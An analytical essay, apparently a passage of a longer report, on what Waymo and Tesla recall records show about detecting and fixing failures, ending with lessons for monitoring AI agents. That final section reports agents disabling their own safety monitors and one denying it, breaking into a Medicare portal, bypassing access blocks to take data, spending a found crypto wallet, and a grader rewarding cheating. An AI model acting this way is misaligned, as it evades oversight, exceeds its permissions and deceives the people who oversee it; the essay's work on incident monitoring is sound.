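By October 29, the district had counted 12 violations, and its lawyer asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and correct the problem. Waymo replied on November 5 that it had made certain software updates. When the district wrote again on November 20, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), it had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's reply. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

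The law requires drivers to wait until the bus moves off, even if nobody is in their path. Waymo said its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. This may be literally true even in the case of the student, who had already cleared the car's lane, but children were visible in six of the videos KXAN reviewed.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. When Waymo announced the recall on December 5, it still considered its software fixes sufficient and still refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

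The district concluded too early, from the five later violations, that the updates weren't working. The latest of the 19 violations was on November 14, and Waymo didn't finish updating its cars until November 17, so all five could have involved cars still running the old software. Waymo deserves some of the blame if its letter implied that every car had already been updated. A violation on December 1 was much stronger evidence, because by then every car had the new version. The district's police chief cited it as proof that the changes had not resolved the problem, in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

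The district's letter also reached NHTSA. On November 24, the director of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. It had been comparing the risk with that of human drivers since October 30 and might have decided the same anyway, but the timing suggests that the pressure contributed to the decision.

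Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, all from September 25 onward, but Austin alone counted 19 violations, starting in August. Waymo didn't broadly deploy the August release until mid-September, so the earliest violations probably had other causes. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, which also suggests a problem older than that release.

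The detection lag depends on what counts as the failure. It was at most 71 days for the specific mechanism in the recall, but may have been five months or more for Waymo cars illegally passing school buses for any reason.

### What a clean record can prove

Before August 2025, Waymo's engineers could have seen a long run of school-bus encounters without this failure and concluded that the software was safe. The rule of three is a quick statistical check of how strongly such a record supports that conclusion.

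Suppose a fleet has met n stopped school buses and passed none of them illegally. If the true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

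p ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet has 3,000 encounters without a failure, engineers can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a lower rate.

Now suppose the software fails once in 10,000 encounters. After 10,000 encounters, there is a 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, chance that engineers have seen no failures. Even then, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 3,333, three times the true rate. The engineers need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 3,000 encounters a week, that takes ten weeks of normal service, during which three illegal passes are expected.

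A new release can also reset the count. Waymo's encounters without a failure before August provided little evidence about the version with the new prediction method. If a company changes the relevant software every month, it may never reach 30,000 encounters with the same version.

The rule also assumes that the encounters are independent, and on real streets they often aren't. The 13 events behind Waymo's construction-zone recall happened on three days: one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. Cars with the same software reached similar closures and made the same mistake, so a fleet like this could go months without a failure and then have seven in a day.

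Suppose the 30,000 school-bus encounters consist of 100 visits to each of 300 bus stops. If the layout of the stop alone determines whether the car fails, repeat visits add no information. The fleet then has only 300 independent encounters, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, which is 100 times higher than if all 30,000 encounters were independent.

Usually the correlation is only partial. A common approximation for the effective number of encounters is

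n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of visits to each stop and r is the correlation between visits to the same stop. With m = 100 and r = 0.1, the 30,000 encounters are worth about 2,750, and the upper bound is roughly 1 in 900. Even a weak correlation makes the record much less informative.

A test that Waymo and the Austin district ran in early December illustrates both problems. The district provided seven school buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. If the cars had 200 encounters with the buses (the number is a guess) and no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. The real bound would be weaker, because every encounter was in the same lot with the same seven buses. Such a test can expose a common failure or force a particular conflict, but it can't show that a rare failure has been eliminated.

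### When nobody checks unless there is a crash

A clean record also means little if nobody would have noticed a failure. If the company notices only a fraction d of its failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n encounters rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). With 30,000 encounters and a one-in-ten chance of noticing each failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations by Waymo cars. The lack of records is reassuring only if the district's buses would have recorded a violation. Atlanta's schools found their cases with stop-arm cameras, which not every school system has (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). How often the cars encounter stopped school buses also matters, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that count for each car.

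If monitoring starts only when there is a crash, d is zero for every violation that ends without one. The upper bound is then infinite, so the record can't be used to estimate how often these violations happen. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has this limitation, so it would not have revealed any of the illegal passes in the recall.

Waiting for a crash to reveal a failure can take a very long time. Suppose illegally passing a bus leads to a collision once in 10,000 times. At Austin's rate of 1.5 illegal passes a week, the first collision there would take about 128 years on average. A fleet with 100 times as many violations would still take more than a year on average, and its first collision would come after about 10,000 illegal passes.

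A company can avoid this wait by searching its logs for the violation itself, such as a car moving off while a school bus's stop arm is extended. This should work well for the recalled school-bus behaviour, because those cars had detected the bus and were yielding to it before they drove on. It would work badly for the cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs. If the software never recognised a sign, the log may contain no sign to search for, so the drive would look normal.

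To find that kind of failure, the company needs information from outside the car, such as the road authority's list of planned closures. Austin's cameras were valuable for the same reason. They recorded the positions of the stop arm and the car whether or not the car's software had detected the bus.

Someone still has to review what such a search finds, because some of the passes would be legal. State laws differ on whether drivers must stop for a school bus on a four-lane road or across a median. Austin already had contractors and police officers doing this review for every other driver in the city.

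## Whether the fixes work

After a recall, the manufacturer's progress reports count the vehicles that have received the remedy but don't show whether the failure stopped. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), for example, lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in the Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025. By then, NHTSA had spent 20 months examining whether that remedy was adequate. Waymo's school-bus and freeway remedies reached every affected car, but Waymo cars later repeated the failures those remedies were meant to fix.

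### What each type of remedy can guarantee

The remedies in these recalls change one or more of six things.

| What changes | Example | What the remedy can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A priority | Staying stopped for a school bus now outranks making way for it | The car follows the new order when it recognises both demands | That it recognises the bus and its signals |
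| A detector | Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Nothing absolute, though the car should miss fewer zones | That it never misses one |
| A map | Corrected road edges near utility poles | Correct information about places someone has checked | Anything about places that have changed since |
| The operating limits | No freeway driving | The failure can't happen where the cars don't go | That the software is any better |
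| The driver's warnings | Larger Autopilot alerts | The alert appears when its conditions are met | That the driver responds in time |
| A feature, by removing it | Tesla's rolling stop | The coded function no longer runs | That other software won't produce the same behaviour |

Operating limits give the firmest guarantee, but only if the company can tell in advance when a limit applies. That's easy for freeways, because every route either uses one or doesn't. It's harder for floods, because Waymo's weather limits and map updates work only if someone predicts where deep water will collect.

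Removing a feature is an equally reliable fix when the feature is a coded function. But a year after Tesla agreed to disable rolling stops, it filed another recall that again listed cars not coming to a complete stop.

Many remedies combine several of these changes. Waymo's June freeway remedy changed a detector, a priority, the car's speed and the powers of the company's remote staff. Using several protections at once is good engineering, but if the cars still fail, outsiders can't easily tell which part of the remedy was inadequate.

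### School buses after the fix

NHTSA opened its recall query on school buses, RQ26006, on November 6, 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished updating its cars. NHTSA wrote that it had found "a large number" of reported incidents and that most of them happened after the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to CBT News, slightly fewer than the 3,067 driving systems in the recall.

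The finding shows that the behaviour continued, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. Most of the incidents could have come after the fix because that period was much longer. If the count runs from the August 2025 release to the opening of the query, it covers about 13 school weeks before the fix was complete and, allowing for holidays, about 35 after it. At a constant weekly rate, about 73% of the incidents would have come after the fix. NHTSA hasn't published the actual percentage, but if its "majority" is 60%, the weekly rate fell by 44%, and if it is 85%, the rate roughly doubled.

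Austin's counts allow another rough check. The district had counted 19 violations up to November 14, 2025, at about 1.5 a week, and 24 by mid-January. Allowing three weeks for Thanksgiving and the winter break, about five and a half school weeks passed between the fix and the later count. If the fix had no effect, the district should have seen about eight more violations in that time. If the fix eliminated the recalled mechanism, and that mechanism had caused 12 of the first 19 violations (the number of citations Waymo attributed to it), the district should have seen about three more. It saw five, which is about equally compatible with both possibilities.

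The best-documented incident after the fix points to a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way on an undivided road, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

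Changing the priority could not have prevented this. The new priority requires the car to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, but the agent had just told it that there was no such bus. The car had stopped correctly and sent the agent a sensible question. The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the agent answered wrongly. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have been influenced by the four other vehicles that passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped. Unfamiliarity with Texas law is a less likely explanation, because the question was about what the agent could see.

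The design is probably partly responsible, because it let one wrong answer release the car. Waiting for a bus takes about a minute, but leaving too early could kill a child. A design that reflected this difference would accept a "yes" from one person but ask for confirmation of a "no", or keep the car waiting if its own cameras still detected a stop arm.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. It is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It's unknown how many of the incidents in NHTSA's query involved remote staff.

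### Repeated fixes on the freeway

Waymo has tried three times in 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

| What Waymo changed | What happened next |
|---|---|
| April: restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures | May 18: seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 16 to 29: updated the software in every car | October 1 to November 9: eleven more closed-lane incidents |
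| November: stopped driverless freeway trips | The final remedy is still in development |

Rivers reports that, in the filing for recall 26E086, Waymo counted eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which police slow every lane at once. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how an officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

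California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on November 11 and announced the restriction six days later. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite the company's earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Before it allows Waymo back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for Waymo's return.

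Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips throughout the country, although the order applied only in California. It had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Recall 26E086 followed later that month, with the freeway pause as its interim remedy. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

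### Tesla's remedies

NHTSA opened RQ24009, its query into the Autopilot remedy, on April 25, 2024, just over four months after Tesla filed the recall. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, and they fell into the same three categories as the crashes before the recall. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost traction; and in five, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

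NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) adds details that show the limits of several parts of the remedy.

- Tesla added an option to turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk. With this option on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. It was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could switch it on and off, even while driving.
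- After releasing the new attention check for drivers who had just turned Autopilot on, Tesla changed its sensitivity and the period it covers.
- The suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lasted one week.
- The alerts became larger and moved higher on the screen, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y.

NHTSA's test centre compared cars with and without the remedy while the cabin camera was covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This result is damaging because the remedy was supposed to improve the warnings, but it provides little evidence about how the system performs when the camera can see the driver.

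Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) asks why the updates weren't part of the remedy. The wet-road update seems particularly relevant because cars that lost traction usually left their lane almost immediately, so a better warning would rarely have given the driver time to act.

The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types. The count alone doesn't show how much the remedy reduced them, because that also depends on how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for any prediction Tesla had made of how many crashes the single-pull option would prevent. Those figures could have answered much of the question, but NHTSA doesn't appear to have published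 an outcome.

The evidence on Tesla's camera warnings is more specific. Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine known low-visibility crashes. Affecting a crash may not mean preventing it, so three is closer to an upper limit on the number prevented than an estimate of it. Nine crashes are also a small sample. If they were representative, the update could plausibly affect anywhere from 7% to 70% of such crashes.

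### Why a fix can fail

These cases suggest four explanations, and more than one may apply to the same remedy.

The best-supported explanation is that one behaviour had several causes and the company fixed only some of them. If a cause produces a share s of the incidents, and the fix eliminates a fraction e of the incidents from that cause, the rate afterwards is

(1 − s × e) × the old rate.

By Tesla's own analysis, even a perfect camera update would prevent at most a third of the crashes. The recalled priority may have caused 12 of Austin's first 19 school bus violations, in which case correcting it would leave 37% of the old rate. The January 12 incident confirms that at least one other cause of the same behaviour remained after the fix.

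A company can also fit a patch too closely to the examples it knows about. Waymo seems to have done this with its first freeway fix, which dealt with planned closures like those in Phoenix but not with cars that entered between cones. According to the recall report, the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". This would not have helped the car on Interstate 280 if it detected no construction zone. It is unclear whether the eleven autumn incidents resembled the earlier ones, because the published accounts don't describe most of them.

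A later software update can undo a fix. Tesla changed part of its Autopilot remedy after releasing it, although NHTSA didn't state in its letter whether the check became stricter or more lenient. An update may also have undone a fix before Waymo's freeway incidents, since the recall lists none between late June, when Waymo returned to freeways, and October. That pattern could equally have arisen because Waymo expanded its freeway driving in the autumn, or because the cars involved were sixth-generation ones that the June recall didn't cover. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. An investigator would need to know which software version each car was running at the time of each incident, and could then run the older version on the same situation.

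The fourth possibility is that someone judges the fix a success because the reports stop, which is sometimes reasonable. Tesla released a software update in early 2022 that preceded a large fall in reports of unexpected braking. When NHTSA closed its investigation, reports had fallen from 300 when it opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). Some owners may have become used to the braking or stopped complaining, but that probably doesn't explain such a large fall.

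In June 2026, NHTSA used similar evidence to close an investigation into lost power steering in 376,241 Teslas, a figure reported by Quartz (2026). The cause was excess voltage, which could damage a circuit board. Complaints clearly fell after a software update, and NHTSA will keep monitoring the remedy, according to 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026).

In both cases, a driver would feel the failure and could report it. A decline in reports is much weaker evidence that a fix worked if nobody in the car notices the failure, or if the company can't find the events in its own data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly in the low-visibility case, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A decline in known crashes after an update could therefore reflect either better software or poor records.

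### How long does a fleet have to stay quiet?

A period without new incidents is evidence that a fix works once it has lasted longer than chance would easily explain. In Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, the company linked 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, all between September 25 and November 14, 2025. Counting both end dates, that is 51 days, or an average of one citation every 4.25 days.

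If the fix did nothing and the citations occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of t days without one is

e^(−12t/51).

If the event rate has not changed, the probability of seeing no events in t days falls to 5% when 12t/51 is about 3, which makes t about 12.7 days. After 13 comparable days without an event, engineers can therefore reject the hypothesis that the rate is unchanged, with 95% confidence.

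They can't conclude much more than that. If the fix had only halved the rate, there would still be a 22% chance of 13 quiet days. To show that it had cut the rate by at least 90%, they would need about 127 quiet days. The starting rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only 12 citations. Chance could produce that many even if the expected number were as low as about 6, in which case the first test would take about 25 days.

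The "comparable" requirement is also hard to meet. Waymo completed the update on Monday, November 17, so 13 days later was the Sunday after Thanksgiving. If the schools closed for all of Thanksgiving week, those 13 days included only four school days. The original 51 days included 37 weekdays, or about one citation every three weekdays. At that rate, the test needs about ten school days, and four school days would pass without a citation 27% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The next school day was December 1, when a Waymo car illegally passed another bus in Austin.

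Changes in fleet size distort the count in the other direction. If the fleet doubles, an unchanged defect should produce twice as many incidents, so about six days without an incident would be as informative as 13 were before. If the company keeps half its cars away from schools, the test takes twice as long. If it stops driving on freeways, a year without a freeway incident provides no evidence about the software.

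Counting encounters solves both problems. Suppose Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week during those 51 days. They would have received about one citation per 1,800 encounters, so the test would need about 5,500 encounters without a citation, however long that took. Engineers should also wait until the camera footage has been reviewed, because some citations may not have arrived yet.

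Even a long period without freeway incidents may not mean a fix worked. In the spring, Waymo's cars entered construction zones on three days out of 38. At that rate, 38 days without an incident would be enough to reject the idea that nothing had changed. After Waymo returned to freeways on June 25, at least 98 days passed before the first incident in the November recall. If there were no others in that time, something had improved, or the cars were meeting far fewer closures. The second is possible because Waymo only "began to resume" freeway driving in June. Without a count of the closures its cars passed, nobody outside the company can tell which it was.

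### Should the cars keep driving in the meantime?

Waymo described its two November recalls as voluntary and as standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company has also corrected software before filing, as it did for school buses and police hand signals. It called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents".

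The recalls were voluntary only in that NHTSA had not ordered them, which is true of nearly all recalls. They also came days after California's ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), which makes it hard to credit Waymo's initiative alone. The nationwide pause is better evidence for the company's position, because California had no power to require it in Arizona, Texas or Florida.

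Waymo's best argument for continuing to drive is its low crash rate, but the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and can't show whether a particular fix has worked. Waymo had twice resumed freeway driving after a fix, and both times its cars entered closed lanes again. It was reasonable for California to ask for evidence before a third attempt. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

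Keeping cars off freeways makes trips longer and takes the cars past more junctions and pedestrians. It could also prevent the company from gathering the evidence it needs to end the restriction. Waymo has avoided this by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car reaches the workers.

Such testing could be fairly quick. Suppose the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it encounters. The cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without attempting to enter one, and any intervention by the specialist would count as a failure. If 50 test cars each encountered four closures a day, they would finish in 15 days. They would need longer if they kept encountering the same few closures, and engineers would have to stage the rarer layouts on a test track. These figures are hypothetical,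 and Potter's account of the DMV's conditions mentions no numerical threshold. Agreeing on one before the tests begin would stop either side from changing the standard after seeing the results.

The same approach is harder to apply to school buses, because the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours a day. A narrower restriction might have been enough. The district knows where and when its buses stop, so Waymo could have routed its cars around those streets at those times while it tested the fix with specialists on board. If a schedule was wrong or a bus ran late, the bus could still have met a driverless car. But the restriction would have prevented many of the encounters, with much less disruption than suspending the whole service.

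## What the vehicle record implies for monitoring AI agents

Austin's school district could ask Waymo to keep its cars away from buses at certain hours because the district had its own cameras and its own count of violations. It's less obvious who could collect such evidence independently about an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to carry out many steps on someone's behalf. An agent may ignore an instruction inside a company's computers, where there is no bystander to film it.

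The vehicle record supports a fairly hopeful argument about monitoring:

1. Many copies run the same policy, so one failure is evidence about all of them.
2. People outside the company can see failures.
3. A standard of conduct exists, so people can agree on what counts as a failure.
4. Someone can count the opportunities to fail.
5. Therefore, a few outside observations can reveal a widespread failure and roughly how common it is.

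NHTSA reasoned in much the same way when it inferred from one video and Waymo's weekly mileage that other cars had probably passed school buses too. For AI agents, the first premise mostly holds, but the other three only partly hold.

### One policy, many copies

All copies of an AI model share the same trained network, so a behaviour seen in one copy is probably present in the others. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour. The agents ran on different models and acted three days apart. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

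Copies of an agent differ more than the cars in a fleet do, because each has its own instructions, tools and permissions. A model's output is also partly random, so an agent may misbehave only some of the time in the same situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved, and warns that the model may not repeat the action.

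A real failure is easy to dismiss when it rarely recurs in replays. If it recurs in 5% of replays, engineers who run ten have a 60% chance of not seeing it. They need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can usually notice a company's agent only if it leaves traces on a system the company doesn't own. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began posting on a dormant public wiki. SiliconANGLE reported that a moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. OpenAI later said it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question, to report in research publications.

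An agent can also leave traces that the system's owner misses. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of this from OpenAI. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

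| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

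OpenAI found the breach by searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", much as Austin's officials searched their bus footage after the incident in Atlanta. Both already had the evidence, but nobody had looked for the pattern.

The Medicare delay wasn't unusual. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four it added that week all happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn about three of them until August or September.

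### When an agent's action is wrong

A car that passes a stopped school bus breaks traffic law, whatever its software's objective. For AI agents, the nearest equivalents to traffic law are the user's instructions, the developer's policies and ordinary law about computers and property. These are enough to settle many cases without a special AI law. In one test, for example, an agent wrongly completed a task by making a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found but the testers hadn't given it.

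Monitoring is harder when an agent treats a routine instruction as permission to do something beyond it. On October 3, an agent repairing a testing system switched off the system's security alerts. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. The alerts presumably went out through that app. If so, the agent followed the instruction literally and disabled a safeguard that its user almost certainly wanted to keep.

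OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the October cases. It hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. The cause matters for fixing the model, but a company shouldn't need to know it to detect the failure. The company can forbid agents to change their own monitoring without separate permission, then record any unauthorized change as a violation, whatever the agent's motives.

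### Counting the opportunities

Outsiders can't calculate a rate from the 19 published cases because only OpenAI can count how many tasks its agents carry out.

The number of tasks is also a poor denominator for an agent's failure rate. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, a website or security control blocks them in 1,000, and they bypass the block in 50 of those. The failure rate is 0.005% per task but 5% per block. A customer whose work often runs into access controls needs to know the second figure. The equivalent for vehicles is the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus, rather than per mile.

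Public collections of AI agent incidents have the same reporting bias as recall counts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from documents that the AI company Anthropic published about its own models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may just have published more detail, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also found that many public accounts contain too little information to grade easily.

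### Which car failures the agents resemble

Some of the agent incidents look a lot like the recalls, but none is an exact match.

| Vehicle failure | Agent incident | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A lower priority overrode a higher one (school buses) | A model posted results publicly after its instructions limited them to an internal chat app | OpenAI's written priorities were right |
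| The system detected a hazard but responded too weakly (flooding) | A model questioned whether its actions were ethical, then took data from a website that had refused it access | A model's written reasoning may not explain its actions |
| The rules didn't cover the situation (a stop signal from an officer no longer in view) | An agent spent money from a wallet it had found | A general rule against spending other people's money would have covered it |
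| The company's own standard accepted the behaviour (rolling stops) | An automated grader marked some of the data-taking model's responses correct | Tesla chose its design deliberately |

The public posting most closely resembles a conflict between driving rules. The model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the chat app, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the technique in their own entries.

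Unlike Waymo, OpenAI had ranked the two demands correctly. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives a user's explicit instruction more authority than text the model comes across while working. The model's behaviour was a specification failure if training rewarded finishing the task more than obeying the user, and a performance limit if the model lost track of the instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which makes the second explanation more likely. If so, the case is more like the Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer than the ones that drove past school buses.

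A model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, although its written reasoning contained several questions about whether this was ethical. As with Waymo's car at the flooded road, better detection wouldn't have helped much, because the system had already detected the warning sign.

The grader, another AI model, did not consistently flag the hospital-data behaviour. This points to a specification failure, because the grader was a test that accepted behaviour it should have rejected. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that a similar failure caused OpenAI's most serious incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway," Bengio wrote, as quoted by Forlini.

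In the other October case, an agent removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it hadn't, a denial that ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also describes. Nothing in the vehicle recalls resembles this. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports, but people wrote those reports, and the video still showed what the car had done. Investigators can't rely on an agent's own account, so they need a record that the agent can't alter.

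The sample is also a poor match for cars in public service. The six cases OpenAI published in September all involved unreleased models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). The agent in the Medicare breach was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. A fairer comparison would be a test car that got onto a public road without its full safety software. These incidents show what such models can do, but they are little evidence of how often a released product does it.

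### What the law makes companies report

US vehicle law requires companies to report crashes and also dangerous defects that have hurt nobody, such as Tesla's rolling stop. The AI laws mostly resemble the order that requires crash reports. The dates and deadlines for the two state laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The deadlines for general-purpose models come from the EU's code of practice, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

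| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recall (Part 573) | The company determines that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | In force | Dangers the company hasn't recognised or accepted |
| NHTSA crash order | A crash that meets set criteria | 5 days for serious crashes | In force since 2021 | An illegal school-bus pass with no impact |
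| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | January 2026 | The wallet payment and the hospital data |
| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | Probably the same cases |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 | The wiki posts |
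| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days | August 2, 2026, as enacted | Violations without serious harm |

The start date for Article 73 is uncertain. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months for most uses, and the reporting duty has little effect until a system counts as high-risk. For a general-purpose agent, the duty for general-purpose models matters more.

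Most of the definition of a critical safety incident in California's law requires death, injury or a catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent that denied removing its monitor might qualify, depending partly on whether it was evading oversight or being overzealous, which OpenAI hasn't been able to determine.

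A more basic limit is that none of the AI deadlines in the table can make a company notice a problem. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach and the deadline had run from August 12, the notice would have arrived 57 days after the breach instead of 83, but the 54 days before August 12 would not have changed.

The Next Web points out that the wiki posts fit none of the EU categories cleanly. EU reports also go to regulators rather than the public. According to CTech, OpenAI said that the industry lacks "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", its term for models acting against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, is a voluntary attempt to provide one. In it, OpenAI calls for "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". This is the right aim,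 but a company that chooses which cases to publish can also stop publishing them.

### What to record, and when to look

Companies should log rule violations and near misses even when they cause no damage. After OpenAI added new safeguards, one of its models issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out and had no effect, so a log of only harmful incidents would leave it out. OpenAI judged the incident low-severity, which may be right, but the same command could do real damage on a machine running something important.

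A broader definition has precedents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, counts events that "could have caused harm" as incidents. The OECD's public monitor separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. For example, it lists a warning about future models as a hazard (*OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025).

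A log of violations is much more useful alongside a log of the situations in which an agent could have committed one. The company can record each time an agent is refused access, receives conflicting instructions, or comes across a password or funds that nobody gave it. It should record these situations even when the agent behaves perfectly, because those cases make up most of the total needed to calculate a violation rate.

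With both counts, engineers can check whether agents' behaviour changed after each release. Suppose agents broke a rule 10 times in 10,000 opportunities before an update and 25 times in 10,000 after it. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the 35 violations would be equally likely to fall before or after the update. The chance of at least 25 falling after it would be about 0.8%, so the engineers should suspect the update.

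When the number of known violations rises, engineers should first check whether they have also changed the monitor. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should raise the number of known violations even if its agents don't get any worse. Engineers can separate the effect of a new monitor from a change in the agents' behavior by running the new monitor on the old logs.

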